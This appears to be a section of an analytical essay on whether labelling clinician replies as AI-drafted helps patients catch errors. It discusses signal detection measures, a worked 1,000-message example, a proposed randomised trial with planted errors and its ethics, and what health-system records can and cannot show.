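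General trust in a chatbot does not make up for failing to spot its errors. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more were more accurate when its answer was correct and less accurate when it was incorrect.

### Errors a patient can catch

Lay readers have "few independent grounds" for checking medical advice (*What's the Difference?*, 2026). In *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (Du, Paluch and colleagues, 2024), for example, a patient with long-standing neck pain asked GPT-4 for advice while a doctor watched. GPT-4's suggestions included ibuprofen, and the patient thought this seemed right. The doctor called it wrong, arguing that constant use would make the drug less effective, and the patient accepted this explanation.

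The study involved only one patient and one doctor, so it can't show how often patients miss errors. It also doesn't establish that the doctor was right about ibuprofen. The patient could check neither the chatbot's suggestion nor the doctor's reason, but had better grounds for trusting the doctor. GPT-4 had repeatedly stated that it was not a doctor, but this didn't help the patient find a problem with the ibuprofen.

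Patients do know some things better than their clinicians. Du and colleagues point out that they can notice when an account misrepresents their experience. If Ellis's reply had said that Dana started lisinopril three months ago, or thanked her for mentioning a fever she never had, she would probably have noticed at once. She could also catch a reference to a medicine she stopped taking last year, another patient's name, or an answer to a question she didn't ask. Ellis could catch some of these errors by checking the chart, but the chart may be out of date.

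Patients need medical knowledge to notice other errors, such as the missing warning, a wrong explanation of a symptom, or a dose that is too high for someone with weak kidneys. Dana could look some of these up, but only if something made her suspicious.

Of the four errors that most physicians missed in the portal simulation by Biro and colleagues, the two more dangerous ones are also harder for patients to catch. A patient with the bottle in her hand might well spot a misspelt drug name, and she could look up the current guidance on COVID-19 vaccination if she thought to check it. But a parent would need to know something about diabetes to realise that a vomiting child might have ketoacidosis, and a patient would need to know the signs of a blood clot.

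A clinic could help patients notice more errors by having each reply state the facts it relies on, such as "You started lisinopril three weeks ago and have a dry cough but no other symptoms." Dana could check each of those facts, and if her lips had begun to tingle, she might write back to say so. None of these studies tested this approach, and it would not help if Dana didn't know a fact was relevant to the medicine and the reply didn't tell her.

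### When a chatbot and a physician disagree

Patients who doubt a reply can now ask their own chatbot about it. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 people in China who had used AI to interpret their symptoms, and surveyed another 546. When the AI and the physician differed on minor points, interviewees usually asked the physician questions or consulted another physician. They seldom rejected the physician's authority.

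One patient had radiating pain that the AI thought could be shingles. A physician saw no rash and recommended a breast examination instead. Another physician later confirmed that shingles can cause such pain, and the breast examination found nothing wrong. The patient trusted the first physician less afterwards but kept seeking medical care. The disagreement between the AI and the first physician led to a second medical opinion, which is roughly what a clinic would want if one of its replies were wrong.

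Many interviewees hid their use of AI from their physicians because they worried about seeming distrustful, though those who mentioned it generally had good experiences. If Dana read a warning about swelling in her chatbot's answer, she might ask Ellis a vague question instead of telling him what was missing from his reply.

Patients cannot depend on a chatbot to check the reply either. Du and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Bean and others in which 1,298 lay people worked through medical scenarios. Those with access to a language model were no better than a control group at choosing the right kind of care, and worse at identifying relevant conditions, although the models did well when used alone. Participants left out important details and had trouble using the models' suggestions. Ding and Wang's survey found that people who rated their AI's explanations highly also felt better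 able to judge their symptoms, but it did not test whether their judgements were right.

Agreement between an AI and a physician can also mislead patients. Interviewees trusted their physicians more when the AI and the physician were "pointing in the same direction." That is reasonable if the physician reached the conclusion independently. But if a model drafted the physician's message, a patient who sees no label can't tell that she may be comparing one model's output with another's. Both outputs may omit the same warning.

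### What a label could do at best

Dana could therefore learn from a label that her chatbot's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The label could also prompt her to check the parts of a reply she knows about. The best evidence for this kind of benefit comes from an experiment with a much easier task.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to classify images of fictional tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI gave advice on each of 60 images and was always wrong about one type of image, which made up 10 of the 60. Before starting, some students read that 20% of the advice was wrong, some read that 80% was correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy.

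When the AI was wrong about an image, students who had not been told how accurate it was made errors 29% of the time, compared with 20% for those who had read that 80% of its advice was correct and 13% for those who had read that 20% was wrong. The warning that 20% was wrong did not detectably harm performance on the other images. The difference between the warned and uninformed students was clear only in the second half of the task, as the uninformed students came to follow the AI more. In a later experiment, a general warning about AI errors also helped, but warned students who used the AI still made more errors than students who worked without it.

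These students knew the rule and could check all the advice against the picture. Dana can likewise notice when a reply gets her medicines wrong, but not when it omits a side effect she has never heard of. An AI label is also weaker than the warning, because she learns from it who wrote the draft but not how often such drafts are wrong.

Suppose 100 patients receive faulty replies and 30 of them could recognise the error (an invented figure). If a label worked as well as the warning, which cut the share of accepted errors by 16 percentage points, about 5 more of those 30 patients would catch the error (30 × 0.16). The label wouldn't help the other 70, who would need the missing or corrected fact. Dana, for example, would need a sentence about swelling of the lips, tongue or throat.

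## Measuring whether reliance matches reliability

A clinic that surveys patients before and after it starts labelling AI-drafted replies can learn whether their trust has changed, but not whether the messages they question are the unreliable ones.

### Felt trust and warranted reliance

An exchange of letters in October 2026 concerned a study that measured trust but not whether the trust was deserved. In *Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support*, Zhang, Bae and colleagues (2026) had 33 people, mostly graduate students, try two versions of a tool that explains predictions about cannabis intoxication. Both versions used the same prediction model, but one also analyzed the user's face and typed words for signs of emotion and adapted its explanations to them. Participants found this version clearer, easier to use and more trustworthy.

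Sorin and Klang (2026), in *Empathy Cuts Both Ways in Clinical AI*, objected that the study hadn't tested whether people made better decisions or spotted errors. They wrote that empathy can help a stressed clinician accept correct advice, but "may also make wrong advice harder to reject". Bae, Zhang and colleagues agreed in their *Authors’ Reply* (2026) that they had measured only perceptions, and that their data neither show nor rule out such an effect. They added that people may consult a tool because they can't judge the answer themselves. Dana is in that position whenever she writes to Ellis.

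Sorin and Klang propose showing people correct and wrong advice, each written in both empathic and neutral language. If empathy improves understanding, people should accept more of the correct advice and reject more of the wrong advice. If it only persuades, they may accept more of both. Researchers could test an AI label this way to see whether it helps patients tell correct advice from wrong advice or only makes them warier of both.

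### Hits, false alarms and d'

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates these two effects. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work. For patient messages, a hit is a wrong message that a patient questions, and a false alarm is a sound message that a patient questions. The hit rate is the share of wrong messages questioned, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound messages questioned. Discrimination is then

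d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Patients who question faulty and sound messages equally often have a d' of 0, however many they question. In the earlier example of 100 replies with 5 faulty ones, patients who questioned 20 at random have a d' of 0, while those who also questioned 20 but caught 4 of the 5 faulty ones have a d' of 1.8.

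A second measure, the criterion, is how reluctant people are to question a message. It equals −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], and it falls as people become more suspicious. If a label lowers the criterion and leaves d' unchanged, it has made people more suspicious without making them better at telling wrong messages from correct ones.

| | Wrong messages questioned | Sound messages questioned | d' |
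| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No discrimination | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| No discrimination, more suspicion | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Some discrimination | 20% | 5% | 0.80 |
| Same discrimination, more suspicion | 32% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Less discrimination, more suspicion | 25% | 10% | 0.61 |

In the last row, patients are worse at telling wrong messages from sound ones, even though they question 25% of the wrong messages instead of 20%. They also question 10% of the sound ones, up from 5%. At that false alarm rate, the hit rate would have to reach about 32% to keep discrimination where it was.

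By this measure, lay readers have some ability to tell good medical advice from bad. The average rejection rates in Denecke and Gabarron's survey give a d' of about 1.3, and those for the GPT-3 answers in Shekar and colleagues' experiment give about 0.5. Both estimates are rough because they pool people and questions of varying difficulty.

Some researchers define hits and false alarms the other way round. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means accepting correct advice and a false alarm means accepting incorrect advice. Swapping the definitions leaves d' the same but reverses the sign of the criterion, so a reader who compares criteria across studies could mistake suspicion for trust.

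Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that measured this objectively, and describe the measures as fragmented. Attempts to improve reliance helped in seven of the studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six, so a clinic shouldn't assume that labeling messages as AI-written will help.

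### Labels and discrimination in other experiments

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested the label "AI-generated" on true and false news headlines in two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and the UK. The label made people rate both kinds of headline as less accurate, so it seems to have made them more suspicious in general without helping them tell true from false. The drop in ratings was small, about a third of the drop from labelling a headline as false.

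In the second experiment, some participants read an explanation of what "AI-generated" meant. The label caused no detectable scepticism among those told that AI had only written a first draft. Ellis's reply also began as an AI draft, so an accurate notice might do little to make Dana sceptical.

Readers may also draw conclusions from a missing label. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people to judge news posts with images in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. Labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims, but also more hesitant about true ones. People were more likely to believe a false claim when it came with an unlabelled, human-made image. They seem to have treated the label as a judgement of the claim, although it described only the image. A clinic that labels some replies could make its unlabelled ones seem safer than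 they are.

Labeling a message as AI-written sometimes has little effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages were about equally persuasive whether readers thought an AI or a policy expert had written them.

Fabio, Rantuccio and Bruno (2026), in *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, directly calculated d', a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. They showed 103 people 30 answers to maths problems, labelled as coming from either "ChatGPT" or a "Computer". People accepted 68.0% of the answers labelled "ChatGPT" and 63.4% of those labelled "Computer", and the difference came mainly from simple arithmetic. On the trick questions, where some answers were wrong, d' was −0.08 with the ChatGPT label and −0.07 with the computer label, which is not a detectable difference. But participants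 could hardly tell right from wrong on these questions under either label, so the task was probably too hard to show a benefit.

AI support did improve accuracy in a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of about 106,000 women, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). AI-supported reading of the scans detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. By a rough calculation, d' rose from 2.8 to 3.0. The AI supplied information about the scan itself, whereas Dana learns nothing about lisinopril from an AI label.

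### What a label might achieve in 1,000 drafts

A worked example can show how much these differences matter in a clinic. It rests on five assumptions:

- Clinicians send all 1,000 drafts, with or without edits. Real clinicians discard most drafts, so these are 1,000 that they chose to use.
- 70 of the drafts (7%) are unsafe. This is the share that oncologists found in GPT-4's answers to invented questions, and newer models may do better.
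- Clinicians miss two thirds of the unsafe drafts, as in the simulation with 20 physicians, and fully correct the rest. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 physicians failed to fix each error, so the share could be as high as three quarters.
- Patients query 5% of messages without a label and 10% with one, whether or not the message is wrong. Both figures are invented.
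- Every query about an unsafe message leads someone to correct it in time. This is generous, given how many steps a patient has to complete.

About 47 unsafe messages then go out (70 × ⅔), along with 953 sound ones. Without a label, patients query about 2 of the unsafe messages and 48 of the sound ones. With the label, they query about 5 unsafe messages and 95 sound ones. Before rounding, the label leads patients to catch 2.3 more errors and query 47.7 more sound messages.

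The table compares this with a label that increases queries only about wrong messages, and with better review by clinicians, who now miss half of the unsafe drafts.

| | Unsafe messages sent | Caught by patients | Not caught | Queries about sound messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No label | 47 | 2 | 44 | 48 |
| Label doubles all queries | 47 | 5 | 42 | 95 |
| Label doubles queries about wrong messages only | 47 | 5 | 42 | 48 |
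| No label, clinicians miss half | 35 | 2 | 33 | 48 |

The ideal label prevents about 48 needless queries to the clinic but catches no more errors than the alarming one, because patients still question only 10% of the wrong messages. They would have to question about 29% of them for the label to reduce uncaught errors to 33, as better review does.

Clinicians could match the effect of either label by missing slightly fewer unsafe drafts. If they missed 63% instead of 67%, about 42 errors would remain uncaught without any label. If each of the 50 extra queries from the alarming label takes staff five minutes, the queries take about four hours in total. If clinicians spent that time on review instead, they would have 15 more seconds for each of the 1,000 drafts. Nobody has measured whether 15 more seconds would reduce misses that much.

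Extra suspicion can still be worthwhile even if patients can't tell unsafe messages from sound ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for how strict a checker should be, based on how common errors are and how much each outcome matters. Here there are about 20 sound messages for every unsafe one, so a patient who can't tell them apart should query every message if missing an unsafe one is more than 20 times as bad as a needless query. That is easily true of a missing warning about a swelling throat, but perhaps not of a milder error.

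If patients followed this advice, the clinic would have to answer 1,000 queries, and a second review of each draft might be cheaper. The balance also depends on the error rate. If only 1% of drafts were unsafe, about 7 errors would reach patients, and the alarming label would prompt roughly 150 extra queries for each additional error caught.

### The missing trial

The figures for patient queries are invented because no published trial appears to have varied an AI label and a human contact independently, using both sound and faulty messages. Denecke and Gabarron varied the accuracy, tone and disclaimers of chatbot advice, but didn't test every combination.

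A suitable trial would recruit adults who use a patient portal and have them read messages to fictional patients in a mock portal. Researchers would randomly assign each person to one of four groups: neither a label nor a human contact, a label only, a human contact only, or both. Every message within a group would have the same features, because people who saw labels on only some replies might treat the unlabelled ones as safer, as the news readers did.

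The researchers would write two versions of a reply on each of, say, 24 topics, identical except for an error planted in one. Clinicians who hadn't written the replies would confirm which versions were sound and which were faulty. Each participant would read five sound replies and one faulty one in random order, each on a different topic. Half of the errors should be ones that patients can check for themselves, such as a wrong start date, and half should require medical knowledge, such as Dana's missing warning.

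One faulty reply in six is still far more than the 1 in 21 in the worked example. A lower error rate would be more realistic but would require many more participants. Raising the rate would reduce the number needed, but it might teach participants to expect errors. The researchers could test whether it does by giving some participants two faulty replies.

The trial would measure four outcomes:

- trust, from ratings of the message and of the clinician
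- understanding, from questions about what the reply tells the patient to do
- queries, from whether the participant contacts the clinic through the mock portal
- action, from what the participant decides the patient should do, scored against an answer that clinicians agreed in advance

An omission may cause harm only later, so the measure of action should include a later event. After reading the reply about lisinopril, participants might learn that the patient's lips began to swell on Friday night, then choose whether to wait, write to the clinic, phone it or call 911. The choices of those who read the faulty version would show how many people the missing warning puts in danger, and whether a printed phone number makes up for it.

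All four groups need an ordinary reply button, since real patients can write back without special instructions. Otherwise, offering a human contact would increase queries simply because the other groups had no way to send one. Contacting the clinic should also involve some inconvenience, such as a minute's wait, or participants may query messages they would ignore at home.

It is harder to decide whether to ask participants for their own view before they see the reply. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a person who agrees with an AI may have reached the same conclusion alone. Many researchers therefore record a decision both before and after the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a scheme that uses both decisions, for example by counting over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer and abandons it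 for the AI's wrong one.

Asking people to guess before they read the reply suits tasks where they can form an answer, but Dana wrote to Ellis because she didn't have one. Guessing first might also make her read his reply more critically. The trial could ask a random quarter of participants to guess first and check whether this changes their behaviour.

At the end of the study, participants should be asked whether the messages mentioned AI. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) put a note below short texts on nutrition stating that ChatGPT had written them. Only 41.5% of recipients noticed the note, and it had no detectable effect on recipients' ratings. The main analysis should still include everyone, because a clinic's patients will miss labels too.

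### How many participants the trial needs

Suppose 10% of people query a faulty message without a label and the researchers want to detect a rise to 15%. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

In this formula, p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.15. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding an effect that isn't there, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The formula gives about 683 people per group, and a slightly stricter version gives 686, so a sensible target is about 690 per group, or about 2,760 for four groups.

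That is enough to compare any two groups. Testing whether a human contact changes the label's effect by 5 percentage points would take about twice as many people, or 5,500. If only 41.5% of participants notice the label and the 5-point rise occurs only among them, the average rise falls to about 2 points, and the trial would need about 3,600 people per group. Researchers could save a lot of money by first checking that people see the label.

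A study needs fewer participants if each person reads more faulty messages, but the reduction is less than proportional because a suspicious person tends to query several. For example, if each person reads four faulty messages instead of one, and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, the number needed per group falls from 690 to 276 (690 × [1 + 3 × 0.2] ÷ 4). But if everyone reads the same four errors, even a very large sample would provide little evidence about other errors. The analysis should therefore allow for differences between messages as well as between people.

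Calculating d' separately for each person wouldn't work with so few faulty messages. Someone who catches the only faulty message has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faulty messages. This changes the hit rate to 75% for someone who catches the error and 25% for someone who misses it, so the correction determines most of the result. A statistical model that combines data from all participants can estimate the change in d' without this problem.

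### Keeping planted errors away from real care

Researchers should never send a planted error through a working portal, even to a volunteer. The patient might act on it, a relative might read it, or another clinician might find it in the record months later. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* argues for testing message software in a secure environment isolated from live records. The mock portal in this trial should likewise not connect to real accounts, and each page should state that the patient is fictional.

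Some participants will already be taking the medicines discussed in the messages. The researchers should ask about this beforehand and give those participants messages on other topics, so that nobody taking lisinopril reads a reply that leaves out its most dangerous side effect.

A warning in the consent form that some messages contain errors would be honest, but it would make every group more suspicious. An ethics committee might instead approve a form saying that the messages are not medical advice and that participants will learn some details of the study only at the end.

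Participants then need a debriefing that tells them which messages were faulty. Altay and Gilardi warned their participants that some of the news they had seen was false, and Fabio and colleagues told theirs that the researchers had written the answers. A general warning like these may be enough for headlines and puzzles, but after medical advice it could leave someone believing a faulty message and doubting a sound one.

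The researchers should show each participant the faulty reply beside the corrected one, with the error marked and its danger explained. A short question, such as what to do about swollen lips after taking lisinopril, can confirm that the participant has understood. People who leave early need the same explanation, so the researchers should collect contact details at the start. Participants should also be able to withdraw their data once they know what the study was about. A follow-up a week later would show whether anyone still believed an error.

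### What a health system can track without a trial

A health system can learn something from its own records, but each of the obvious measures has a reassuring interpretation that may be wrong.

| What the health system sees | Reassuring interpretation | Another explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few drafts go out unedited | Clinicians review drafts carefully | They change the tone and leave the errors |
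| Clinicians make many corrections | They are catching errors | The drafts have become worse |
| Few patients query replies | The replies are sound and clear | Patients trust the wrong ones, or can't find the phone number |
| Auditors find few errors | The replies are safe | The auditors overlook omissions |

Guo and colleagues found that studies commonly track message length and edit distance (how much text the clinician changed). In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, one draft about knee and elbow pain had 103 words and the physician's reply had 59. That is a large edit, but shortening a message doesn't necessarily correct anything. Ellis could have made Dana's reply much safer by adding one sentence, which would have counted as a small edit.

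Comparing clinicians can also mislead. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* suggests that physicians' replies may have scored lower for communication because physicians answered harder messages than their colleagues did. A clinician with many corrections might have the most complicated patients.

Patient queries are useful only if staff link each one to the message that prompted it and record whether that message was wrong. Even then, the clinic would know only about errors that patients noticed. To estimate the share of wrong messages that patients query, auditors must review a random sample that includes messages nobody queried.

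Such an audit has to be large. If auditors reviewed 1,000 messages from the worked example, they might find 47 unsafe ones, 2 of which patients had queried. The estimated hit rate would be 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 14%, so the clinic couldn't tell whether a label had doubled it from 5% to 10%. A live trial with no planted errors would have the same problem, because auditors would have to review almost 15,000 messages per group to find 690 naturally faulty ones.

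A live trial should also randomise patients instead of messages, because many patients write repeatedly. The 146,000 conversations that Dartmouth describes came from 10,105 patients, an average of about 14 each. A patient who saw labels on only some messages might again read meaning into the unlabelled ones.

Auditors make mistakes too, and these distort the measured error rate more when unsafe messages are rare. Suppose an auditor correctly recognises 90% of unsafe messages and 90% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 messages, the auditor would flag 42 of the 47 unsafe ones and 95 of the 953 sound ones. The apparent error rate would be 13.7%, almost three times the true rate of 4.7%. If clinicians then improved and sent only 35 unsafe messages per 1,000, the true rate would fall by a quarter, but the apparent rate would fall only to 12.8%. Having a second auditor check every flagged message would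 remove many false alarms, though clinicians often disagree about what counts as an error.

Han and colleagues recommend recording the model version, who was responsible for the review, any corrections and patients' feedback. Without the model version, a clinic might credit a new label for a fall in errors that was due to a software update. Emory, for example, used five models in about two years.

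The result of the worked example depends most on the share of unsafe drafts that clinicians miss, which isn't in any of these records. A health system can estimate this share by having its clinicians review drafts with planted errors in the mock portal. Clinicians may read more carefully because they know they are being tested, so they probably miss at least as large a share in practice.
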